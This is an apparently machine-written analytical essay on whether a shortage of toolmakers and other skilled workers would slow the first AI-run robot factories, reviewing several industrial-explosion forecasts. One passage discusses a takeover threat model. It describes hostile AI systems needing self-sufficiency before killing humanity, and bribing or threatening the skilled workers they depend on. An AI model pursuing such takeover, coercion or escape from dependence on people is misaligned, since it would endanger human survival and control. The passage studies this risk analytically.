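# Would the First AI-Run Robot Factories Need Scarce Skilled Workers?

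## The argument that the first robots and factories need skilled people

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. The name comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The growth comes from a loop in which robots staff factories, the factories make more robots and machinery, and those go into further factories. Davidson and Hadshar describe a large collection of machines, spread over many plants and making parts for one another, that can reproduce only as a group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. They measure the speed of the loop by its doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots, or physical output, takes to double. They tentatively estimate that the early doublings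 would take about a year each.

Human workers would do much of the work at the start. Davidson and Hadshar expect an opening stage of AI-directed labour, in which people do physical work under real-time instructions from an AI system and robots gradually replace them. One objection to the fast forecasts is that this stage may depend on skilled workers. The first robots, tools and factories are made in small numbers, and manufacturers have usually left such work to skilled people because simplifying it for novices does not pay. If these people are hard to find, the loop may start slowly, however fast it could run later.

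### From prototype to full production

Making one of something is a different job from making a million of it, and many manufacturing terms describe how to get from the first to the second. A plastic phone case is a simple example.

The designer begins by 3D printing a single case as a prototype. Printed plastic is often too rough and too weak to sell, so the company orders a mould, a block of metal with a case-shaped hollow into which a press injects molten plastic. The mould is a piece of tooling, which means equipment made specially to produce one design of part or product. Dies, fixtures and gauges are also tooling. A toolmaker is a skilled worker who makes and repairs tooling, usually after several years of training. The toolmaker cuts the hollow using machine tools, which are machines that cut, grind or form metal, such as lathes, milling machines and gear grinders. The toolmaker then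 files and polishes the mould until its halves meet properly. If the case needs a logo on the back, the company also wants a fixture, in this example a cradle that holds each case in the right place so that the worker or machine printing the logo doesn't need skill to position it.

The next step is commissioning, in which technicians install the mould in the press, adjust the settings and test the results until good cases come out reliably. The first few hundred cases may come off a pilot line, a small trial version of the full production line. The production ramp is the period between the first case off the full line and the line reaching its planned output.

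Stanford University's *Injection molding class teaches Stanford students valuable lessons in mass production* (2017) follows engineering students through most of this sequence. They printed prototypes, machined aluminium moulds and then moulded parts in about 30 seconds each. Much of the work came before the moulding, in designing the parts and making the moulds. One student designed delicate mould components for a fountain pen with intricate ribs, realised that making many pens was not feasible and made a screwdriver instead. Another, who made shoelace tags, said the parts looked simple but the mould was "quite complicated to make".

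Commercial figures follow the same pattern. According to MIT's *How do I source custom plastic parts?*, a guide for people bringing a product to market, prototype moulds take four to six weeks and suit fairly small quantities. Production moulds take about three months and last for 100,000 to 500,000 parts, but they cost much more. The set for one very simple electronic product cost around $100,000. Once the moulds are made, a part may cost a few cents. The guide adds that moulding close to home lets engineers spend a couple of weeks at the supplier adjusting the moulds until everything fits.

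Most of the skilled work is done before production starts, in making the moulds and fixtures. Once these exist, the person who loads the press needs little training. The manufacturer pays for the skilled work once, and this is worthwhile only above some number of units, called the volume threshold.

Complicated products make the same move from prototype to production in more formal steps. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* sets out ten levels. At levels 5 and 6, a contractor builds prototype components and then a prototype system, in conditions that partly resemble a shop floor. Design of the production tooling begins only around level 7. Level 8 requires a pilot line with the equipment, instructions, tooling and staff skills that early production will use. By level 9 the contractor has succeeded in producing at a low rate, and by level 10 at the full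 rate, with few design changes left. From level 7 onward, the contractor should no longer rely on laboratory personnel. The department evidently expects specialists to hand over to production staff before volumes rise, but that doesn't settle who makes the tooling and writes the instructions that allow the handover.

*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* attributes low early output to the firm's limited understanding of its new process, which makes the line run slowly and turn out many faulty units. Managers can learn faster by running experiments, but these take capacity away from production, often when the product sells for its highest price. This trade-off would be sharp for a maker of the first capable robots, because it could have put to work any robots it gave up producing to run an experiment.

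### The four premises

The objection to a fast start, written out in full, has four premises:

1. In the early stages of an industrial explosion there are only small numbers of each robot, tool and plant.
2. Work in small numbers is one-off work: people do it once or a few times for a particular product or plant, so its method is not yet a routine, and it takes skill.
3. People with that skill are too few, and training more of them is slow.
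4. AI cannot soon replace these people, or make novices do as well as they do.

If all four hold, early growth runs at the pace of skilled labour, whatever the later doubling time.

Production numbers can be small for several reasons. A new robot model, like any product, starts with a handful of units. Even a very large factory may need only one or two of some special machines, and a plant that makes robots by the hundred thousand might use a single set of moulds for each plastic cover. If AI systems keep improving the robot, each changed part may need new tooling, and the count for that part starts again from one.

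Making metal parts in small numbers has long required skill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* notes that precision machinists often make small batches or single items. Toolmakers file, grind and adjust parts until they fit together, then test the finished tool. Work in these trades can demand accuracy to a ten-thousandth of an inch. Assembly also takes more skill when a small crew builds a large product in one spot from start to finish, because each worker has to know many operations, whereas a worker on a moving line can learn a single operation very quickly.

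The bureau counted 55,200 tool and die makers and 299,500 machinists in the United States in 2024. Apprenticeships last several years, and Fortune (2025) reports that nearly 70 percent of American machinists are over 45. It also cites an estimate by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute that skills shortages could leave 1.9 million manufacturing jobs unfilled by 2033, though that figure covers all of manufacturing and is weak evidence about toolmakers in particular. The bureau projects 11 percent fewer toolmakers by 2034, but it attributes the fall to automation, which reduces demand for some of their tasks, so the fall is not in itself a sign of shortage. That projection is for a fairly ordinary decade, however, and an industrial explosion would raise demand suddenly. The supply of skilled workers would then depend on how many experienced people remained and how quickly they could teach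 others.

The premise about AI could mean that robots do the skilled work themselves, or that AI systems talk an untrained person through it. Both need knowledge that may not have been written down. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about this problem between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this sort of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a generally capable system could do an unfamiliar job badly at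 first and then learn it by trial and error.

A reader makes a more modest version of Lee's point in the comments under a forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion*. The reader describes a machine whose operator has to tighten a certain screw before every use. An AI system, however intelligent, would have to find out about the screw. In the same discussion, Davidson himself calls it "a bit unclear" whether AI instruction alone could raise ordinary workers to the level of the best.

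Evidence on what AI can do here is recent and mixed. The blogger Andy spent a weekend testing AI models on engineering drawings and published the results as *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Anthropic, the AI company, has found its models improving unevenly at robotics. When they control a robot's movements directly, they produce some useful behaviour but rarely complete a whole manipulation task.

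The conclusion needs all four premises. The number of plants that can open in a year is at most the hours of skilled work available that year divided by the hours each plant requires. More capital or computing power can raise that limit only by increasing the hours available or reducing the hours required per plant. Anyone who expects a fast start has to explain which of these would change, and why.

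### Need, scarcity and delay

This argument combines three claims that are easy to mistake for one: that the early stages need skilled people at all, that such people are scarce enough to slow growth, and that the delay is long enough to matter.

The need for skilled people is the easiest part of the argument to establish, because a single toolmaker correcting a mould that nobody else could correct would be enough to show it. This claim is narrower than the claim that AI systems need people. Cotra describes people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee agrees that a society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, where Cotra suggests a thousand. AI would then depend heavily on people's physical labour but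 hardly at all on their skill, so a shortage of toolmakers would not delay anything.

Whether skilled workers are scarce depends on how many are needed and when. The United States has 55,200 toolmakers, which is plenty for one factory even though it is few for a national economy. A rich AI company could also hire them away from carmakers by paying more, which would speed up robot production but slow car production. Skilled work delays a project only if something else has to wait for it. Forethought notes that complex factories often take more than a year to build. If a factory takes eighteen months and its tooling takes six, the need for toolmakers need not delay it, provided that enough of them are free to start on time. Other inputs may take longer. Mines, for example, need 2.6 years for construction and production set-up alone, according to figures cited by a critic in the forum discussion.

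The faster robot numbers grow later, the more an initial wait for skilled labour matters, because it makes up a larger share of the total time. As a hypothetical example, growing from 100,000 useful robots to a billion takes a little over thirteen doublings. If each doubling takes a year, that is about thirteen years, and a two-year wait at the start makes it fifteen. Few people would change their plans over that difference. But Forethought expects doublings to get faster as robot technology improves. If the doubling time halves after every third doubling, the same growth takes less than six years, and the two-year wait lengthens it by about a third.

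### Why the length of the delay matters

A delay in building the first robots and factories would matter partly for economic reasons. Davidson and Hadshar point out that some kinds of technology may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments, and that more factories would mean more energy and chips for AI. They also think a country leading in AI and robotics could turn a fast expansion into a decisive military advantage. A two-year delay at the start would give its rivals time to catch up and governments time to prepare. A ten-year delay would make the expansion look more like ordinary, if rapid, industrialisation.

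In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks would hold back adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Lee allows ten to twenty years between a fully capable prototype robot and cheap, repairable robots everywhere. Lee's figure covers much more than skilled labour, above all repair costs, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't show how far they disagree about skilled labour.

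The delay also affects how long AI systems would depend on people. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself, with its own chips, power supply and robots, if every human suddenly died. Hostile AI systems would have to reach that point before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a philanthropic funder, describes today's systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands" and adds that almost nobody has worked out what progress in robotics implies for self-sufficiency. Dependence is only a partial protection. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them.

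How much the need for workers protects against a hostile AI system depends partly on who those workers are. Cotra says needing a thousand people is very different from needing a million, because a hostile system might find a thousand who were willing to help or could be coerced. The skill required also matters. The system can replace anyone who refuses if the work only takes following instructions through an earpiece. But if it takes a toolmaker with years of practice, a fairly small group could stop the work by refusing, and that group would also be the obvious target for bribes or threats.

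## How forecasts treat the first robots and factories

Forecasters have based their estimates of how fast robots could multiply on the wages a robot would save, the weight of the cars existing plants produce, the growth of wartime industries and the purchases American industries make from one another. Several arrive at a doubling time of about a year. The most cautious forecast is a few million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and only if demand soars at the end of 2027. No forecaster counts toolmakers, machinists or commissioning technicians separately. Their work still affects the results, either as part of an average or because the forecaster expects AI to do it.

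### Estimates from wages and machinery

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought divide the industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed labour, then factories that robots run without human workers, then nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build almost anything. Nanotechnology comes too late to affect the first factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain in output from AI-directed labour and a doubling time for the robot factories.

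Davidson and Hadshar calculate the one-time gain by multiplying three estimates. Workers who wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice from an AI system become about twice as productive. Better planning makes firms about three times as productive. Office workers displaced by AI move into manual work, which doubles the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. Forethought expects this gain within a few years.

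The doubling of worker productivity is based on how much output varies among people in the same job. One study that Davidson and Hadshar cite looked at mostly manual jobs and found a standard deviation of about a fifth of average output. They assume a normal distribution (the bell curve) and place the very best workers three standard deviations above average, which puts their output at 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9 times.

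The researcher David Manheim objected that worker quality may not follow a bell curve but be fat-tailed, with a few people many times better than average. In that case, AI direction could raise output by far more than Davidson and Hadshar expect. He added that most productivity measures cover kinds of work in which nobody can be many times better. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whose own forecast appears below, replied that studies of output normally do find a bell curve, with more lopsided results only in elite knowledge work, though he accepted that the true spread could be wider than the measured one.

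For a shortage of toolmakers, who the studies sampled matters more than the shape of the curve. They compare people who already do the job, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how far the best toolmaker outperforms an ordinary one, but not what a former accountant with an earpiece could do at a toolmaker's bench. The doubling of the workforce has the same gap, because the accountant counts as one more manual worker whether the job is loading a press or grinding a die. Another reader doubted the doubling because manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so their number would not double even if every knowledge worker switched to manual work.

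For the robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of machinery and buildings with the value of what they produce in a year. They give American manufacturing's output in 2022 as $2.6 trillion and its physical capital as $5.4 trillion, so the sector would need just over two years to produce its own value. (They print both figures in billions, which must be a slip, and their summary table turns the division upside down. Neither mistake changes the answer.)

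The two-year estimate leaves out construction time. It also leaves out wages, which make up very roughly half the cost of producing machinery, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset this. They think better management by AI could then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. They imagine robots that do every physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Working day and night would triple the robot's output, and having AI direct it with the skill of the best human workers would double that, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

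Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, mainly because of the factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since the owner may spread that cost over ten years of production. If the stock of robots had to double every year, one year's output would have to pay for a whole new set of factories, and the factory cost per robot would be ten times higher. Companies would also have to build factories in weeks. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming AI replaces the engineers and managers who may account for half of a robot's cost, and arrive at about a year or less. They trust this method less than the comparison of output with machinery.

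Neither calculation allows for a shortage of skill. The comparison with machinery treats everything a factory produces as equally useful for building the next factory. The calculation from wages assumes that the robots already have the abilities of the best workers, presumably including toolmakers.

The note's initial doubling time also varies, from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix that derives it. The appendix also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have all doubled roughly every two years when demand was high. The difference matters for skilled labour because an apprentice who starts at the beginning of a three-year doubling may be useful by the end, but if a doubling takes one year, nearly all the skilled people for the next round of factories must already be trained.

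Davidson and Hadshar use the history of costs in other industries to estimate that robot numbers will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* One listener commented that the bottleneck in manufacturing "has always been tooling and supply chains". A single comment is weak evidence, but it concerns the start of the process, and weekly doublings would come much later.

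### Estimates from converted car plants

A car company already has buildings, power, presses, trained staff and suppliers. Its plants might therefore switch to robots sooner than anyone could build new ones, as American car companies switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), estimated the potential output by weight:

- 90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg each = 135 billion kg a year
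- 135 billion kg × 50 percent = 67.5 billion kg of robots a year
- 67.5 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = about 840 million robots a year

Todd allows 50 percent for losses in the conversion and rounds the result to a billion humanoids a year. He thinks the industry might reach that rate in under five years, starting from perhaps 10,000 a year. Without the car plants, he expects the growth to take much longer. Even if output doubled every year, as Tesla's did in many years, going from 10,000 to a billion would take about 17 years. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any on record.

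Weight is a reasonable first guide to how much steel, aluminium and plastic an industry can handle, but a poor one to how much work each kilogram takes. Readers pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, at a twentieth of the weight. Todd agreed that he should have allowed another factor of two for this, but said it would hardly change the conclusion of such a rough estimate.

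A factor of two covers the extra machining and assembly on a running line, but not the conversion itself. A converted plant can keep its building, its power supply and many of its presses, but it needs almost a complete new set of tooling before it produces anything, because a die for a car door can't be used to make a robot's forearm. Technicians then have to commission the changed line. Todd's estimate has no figure for the tooling or the commissioning. He asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

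One reader who replied was pessimistic. The reader thought that cars, and Teslas especially, were simple products with generous tolerances, and that a humanoid was more like a surgical robot or the vacuum chamber of a chip-making machine, which may cost $3 million. "Such machinery is still hand-made", the reader wrote, and going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The reader gave no data for the 20 years, and surgical robots have to meet standards that warehouse robots do not. But the comment describes fairly well a product at the start of its production ramp, when the number of people who can assemble and calibrate the machine by hand does limit output.

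Maintenance raises a similar problem. Todd budgets a third of a robot's purchase price per year for it. A reader who had often flown to Monterrey, a manufacturing city in Mexico, recalled planes full of technicians going to service factory automation there, and asked who would service the robots. Todd answered that once robots were common, repair shops would be as common as garages. That is probably right for a billion robots, but the first ten thousand would still depend on traveling technicians.

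One reader also argued in the opposite direction, noting that hobbyists can build good mechanical hands at home and that students had made a remotely controlled household robot from roughly $30,000 of parts. Perhaps dexterous robot hands could make more dexterous robot hands without new heavy machinery or production lines. This would avoid most of the tooling, but each robot would have to be built as a one-off, at least at first. The plan therefore works only if AI-controlled hands can already do what those hobbyists and students did.

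Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected faster growth than Todd had estimated. He thought wartime experience suggested that production could grow roughly tenfold a year with only human managers, which would take it from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge and governments waiving regulations, he guessed that production would reach that level within about a year. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, but asked whether today's robots were too clumsy for the tasks limiting production. If so, reaching even 10,000 sufficiently good robots a year might take a long time. Kokotajlo replied that software was the main obstacle, and that humanoids use much the same batteries, motors, electronics and sensors as cars, built to similar tolerances.

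The AI Futures Project had the same sort of conversion in mind for *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario. In the scenario's 2028, America and China set up special economic zones where a superintelligent AI system plans the factories. Many workers who have lost their jobs come for the very high pay. The system talks to them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, "instructing humans in every detail of factory construction". By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month. At that point, a fully independent robot economy would double in size in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens that time further.

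In an appendix, the AI Futures Project assumes that the conversion runs about five times as fast as that of the Second World War, which it calls a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences, with a great deal of uncertainty. The doubling time of a year rests partly on another argument about weight. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 600,000 tons. It produces 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, which is more than twice the plant's estimated weight.

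But much of a car plant's 1.5 million tons of output arrives as finished parts from suppliers, and the comparison leaves out those suppliers' factories. A ton of cars also isn't equivalent to a ton of gear grinders. The comparison makes a doubling time of about a year look physically possible, but it can't show how long the specialised machines and tooling would take to build.

*AI 2027* is the forecast that depends most openly on AI-directed labour, and it would also require the most one-off work. Its factory designs are generations ahead of existing ones, so no toolmaker has made their tooling before and no technician has commissioned anything like them. The scenario works if an AI system can talk a newcomer through such a job. A note allows for a short period in which "some humans are still better than it at some niche skills", because the system has had only a few months of practical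 experience in most occupations. Toolmaking could easily be one of these skills, but *AI 2027* doesn't discuss how that would affect the factories.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in, compared with the end of 2027 in the group's earlier scenario. A later start would probably mean more skilled workers, since ordinary companies would by then have built more robot factories and trained people to set them up.

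### Estimates from past surges in production

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Rivière, a professional forecaster, assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers expand robot production without superintelligence. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, that demand soars at the end of 2027, and that money is no obstacle, then ask how many humanoids the world could be making three years later.

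One of their methods compares annual growth in production before and after the shock in past emergencies. Growth is given as a multiplier, so 2 means that output doubles in a year. The last column here is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
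| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and doubling every nine months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. They multiply that factor by 1.4 to 2.2, a range taken from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber and drones. This gives annual growth by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5. After three years, production would be roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they state as 10 to 30 million.

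These growth rates can also be used to check the estimates from car plants. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion means multiplying output by 100,000. That would take about eleven years at the growth rate of American fighter plane production, and about seven and a half at that of synthetic rubber, the fastest case in the table. Kokotajlo's tenfold growth every year would be much faster than any case in the table. Todd remarked that wartime industry hadn't quite achieved that rate.

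This method comes closest to including skilled labour, because wartime factories also needed toolmakers, and any delay caused by a shortage of them is already part of the growth rates. But nobody can tell from the rates how large that delay was. It might be larger for robots, if they need more tooling than tanks did or if there are now fewer toolmakers to make it. The drone case suggests that some products need very little tooling. Production started in artisan workshops, without conventional factories, and passed two million a year, although these drones are far simpler than humanoids.

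Denain and Rivière's other method is to look directly at what a robot factory requires. A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western countries generally need two years or more, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. These times include installing and testing precision equipment, working out the production process and training staff. The estimate therefore includes some of the most skilled work in a new factory, but only as months on a schedule. That schedule comes from plants that a few experienced companies built one or two at a time, whereas building twenty at once would require roughly twenty commissioning teams.

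Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest. They base this on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot American plant where the robot maker Agility aims to build 10,000 robots a year. They assume output of 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space.

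Denain and Rivière estimate the workforce from the same 20 plants. Building each one takes about 2,000 people, or 40,000 for all 20. Running a battery factory takes about as many people as building it, and running a car plant takes two to three times as many, so the 20 plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 operators. Denain and Rivière write that most of these jobs "don't require highly advanced skills" and that workers could be trained during the year or so of construction.

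RoboFab's staffing plan implies a much higher number. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000 square feet. At that density, 110 million square feet would employ about 786,000 people, more than six times the top of the range. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab comes out above the car industry, but set it aside because large plants need fewer people per robot. That is reasonable for a mature industry, but RoboFab is the only humanoid factory in the staffing calculation, and the first humanoid factories are more likely to resemble it than a car plant that has had decades to cut its labour. RoboFab currently makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, so its output per square foot is also a planned figure.

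The word "most" is also imprecise. If, for illustration, 5 percent of operators need several years of training, 40,000 operators would include 2,000 such people, whom 20 well-funded factories could probably find. A workforce of 786,000 would include about 39,000, which is not far below the total number of toolmakers in the United States. The estimate also covers only people who build or work in the robot factories, while many of the toolmakers would work at other companies, making the moulds and dies before the factory opened.

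Denain and Rivière's final estimate is lower than the one based on past emergencies, partly because factories take time to build and partly because the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints are scarce. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. They mostly leave robots that build robots to a separate set of notes and to future work, and expect such robots to shorten the timeline only after the first few waves of production. Their estimate for the first wave therefore relies entirely on human labour, so the missing breakdown by occupation is a bigger problem than it would be in a forecast that begins with capable robots.

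### Estimates from what industries buy

The broadest forecast, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), covers the whole American economy. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He asks how fast an economy could grow if AGI did all the work, including physical work, using the production methods of 2017.

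His data are input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. The American government's 2017 tables distinguish 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each one holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind can expand. A common textbook version is

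x = Ax + gBx

where x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up in producing it, including replacements for worn-out machines. B gives the machinery and buildings that each industry needs per unit of output, and g is the growth rate. Everything that the industries don't use up becomes new capacity. The solution is the growth rate at which all industries can expand together without any of them running short of another's product. If g is about 0.7 a year, output doubles in about a year.

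Binder finds a doubling time of roughly a year. Construction delays lengthen it, but to well under two years, and if people consumed half of the output it would be 20 months. Robots and computer chips replace workers in the calculation, and even a tenfold increase in their cost makes no significant difference, partly because the robots pay for themselves so quickly. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour recovers its price in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's payback estimate is longer, at five months, almost entirely because they assume a robot costs $100,000.

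The cheaper robot is plausible. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, which is evidence against the idea that humanoids must cost as much as chip-making equipment. But we can't tell from the price how many skilled hours went into the tooling, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of those hours over every robot it expects to sell.

Yearly doubling applies once the economy is automated. Binder models the transition separately, with a simpler table of 71 sectors. If AGI arrived today, he expects overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would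 at first cost more.

Binder comes closest to the problem of the first factories when he writes that the economy has few autonomous robots and that the machine tools for building more "are themselves in short supply". He treats this as a shortage of equipment, which ends when the economy has made enough machine tools. But people both build and use machine tools, and precise ones need careful fitting and adjustment. A shortage of people who can do this work could outlast a shortage of steel or factory space.

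Binder would answer that AGI supplies the skill. He points out that remotely controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate through robots, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. This is good evidence that the hardware is adequate for many jobs, but in each example a trained person supplied the skill. His definition of AGI implies that an AI system could do the same. The examples can't show how soon a real system would meet that definition in a toolroom.

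As a fallback, he suggests that people who lose other jobs could do whatever AI can't, and he regards delay as a minor matter in any case. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" by comparison. This is true for someone guessing the date of the industrial explosion from today. It is less helpful to a government that wants to know how much time it would have after AGI arrived, because those few years would make up most of that time.

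The agreement on a doubling time of about a year is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the forecasters have read one another's work and use similar data on existing industries. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with drawing their attention to the comparison between output and machinery. The AI Futures Project refers readers to an earlier Forethought report whose treatment it largely accepts. If there is a shortage of skilled labour that the industry data don't show, all of the forecasters have probably missed it.

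### What an average can hide

The table below sets out how each forecast deals with skilled labour.

| Forecast | Main result | A separate quantity? | Averaged away? | Assumed solved by AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, AI-directed labour | About 10 times the output | No | Yes, in the productivity of all manual workers | Largely, through real-time advice |
| Forethought, robot factories | Doubling in about a year | No | Yes, in the value of manufacturing output | Yes |
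| Todd | About a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years | No | Yes, in kilograms of car | Not in the main estimate |
| *AI 2027* | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | No | Partly, in the speed of wartime conversion | Yes, apart from a brief gap in niche skills |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | No, only builders and operators | Yes, in past growth rates and total staffing | No |
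| Binder | Yearly doubling, after several years for the first | No | Yes, in the purchases of 402 industries | Yes |

An accurate average can hide a shortage in one small trade. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, five of them toolmakers, and AI direction doubles what the other 995 can do but doesn't help the toolmakers. Average productivity rises by 99.5 percent, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would expect output to double. That could be correct for products that already have their tooling. But the industry can't introduce new products any faster, because each one needs tooling from the same five people. This would barely affect an established factory, but it might be the main constraint on a company trying to open its first robot factory.

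Forecasters who apply averages from existing industries to the first year of robot production will also underestimate how much of the work is one-off. In an ordinary year, most factories make products whose moulds and fixtures they already own, so toolmaking is a small part of the work. A new industry has to obtain all its tooling before it can sell anything.

Small trades also look unimportant when economists measure them by cost. Binder argues that mining can't slow growth much because it is only about 1 percent of output, so the economy could afford large increases in its costs. One could say the same of toolmakers' wages. The argument works for ore as long as a higher price brings more of it to market. Higher pay will attract some toolmakers from retirement or other industries, and it may persuade the rest to work longer hours, but training new ones takes several years. An economy that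 could easily pay its toolmakers ten times as much might still not have enough of them in the first year or two.

The shortage may not exist. An average can hide spare capacity as easily as a bottleneck, and designers who couldn't get a mould might print the part or machine it from solid metal. To find out, a forecaster would have to estimate how many hours of toolmaking and commissioning a robot factory takes, and how many people could do that work. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if one type of machinery became cheaper more slowly than the rest, and nothing could replace it, it could hold back the growth of all the others. They don't extend the warning to types of worker, but it would apply to them too until robots could do their jobs.

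## The production volume at which work can be redesigned for novices

A shortage of skilled workers would matter less if companies could redesign most jobs so that almost anyone could do them. Factories have done this for at least 250 years. Three numbers are enough to roughly estimate the production volume above which redesigning a job saves more than it costs.

### Splitting a skilled job

Suppose a robot company employs a fitter, a skilled assembler, to put together elbow joints. The fitter measures each shaft, picks a spacer of the right thickness, presses in the bearing and greases the gears. The fitter then turns the joint by hand to feel whether it runs smoothly and, if it doesn't, works out why.

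To give this job to novices, an engineer divides it among several stations. At one, a fixture holds the housing so that the bearing can only go in straight and to the right depth. At another, the worker checks the shaft with a gauge instead of measuring it. The shaft is the right size if it passes through one hole but not through a slightly smaller one. At a third, a machine dispenses the grease. *BotQ*, the American humanoid maker Figure's account of its own factory, describes a station that places grease in gearboxes far more accurately than a person with a grease gun. Finally, a test rig turns the joint and shows a green or red light.

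Before the first novice starts work, the company has to pay engineers to design the process, toolmakers to make the fixtures and gauges, and technicians to run trial batches and correct whatever doesn't fit. It also has to pay for writing the instructions and training people. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, describes a fixture as "effectively transferring the skill of the tool maker to the unskilled worker".

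Narrow jobs take less skill because less can go wrong in them. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) models production as a stream of unpredictable problems that a person or machine has to solve in a limited time. Someone who only presses bearings meets fewer kinds of problem than someone who builds the whole joint. In the job-design model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a worker who takes on more steps needs more skill, but dividing the steps among more workers adds hand-offs, and every hand-off takes time.

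### The size of the market

Adam Smith's pin factory is the classic example. Ten workers shared about eighteen operations and made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, though Smith thought none of them could have made 20 a day alone. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* compares Smith's explanation with the almost identical one that the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright gave in 1936 for the falling cost of aeroplanes. Wright's reasons include workers' practice, and the tooling and standard procedures that let a firm use less skilled labour.

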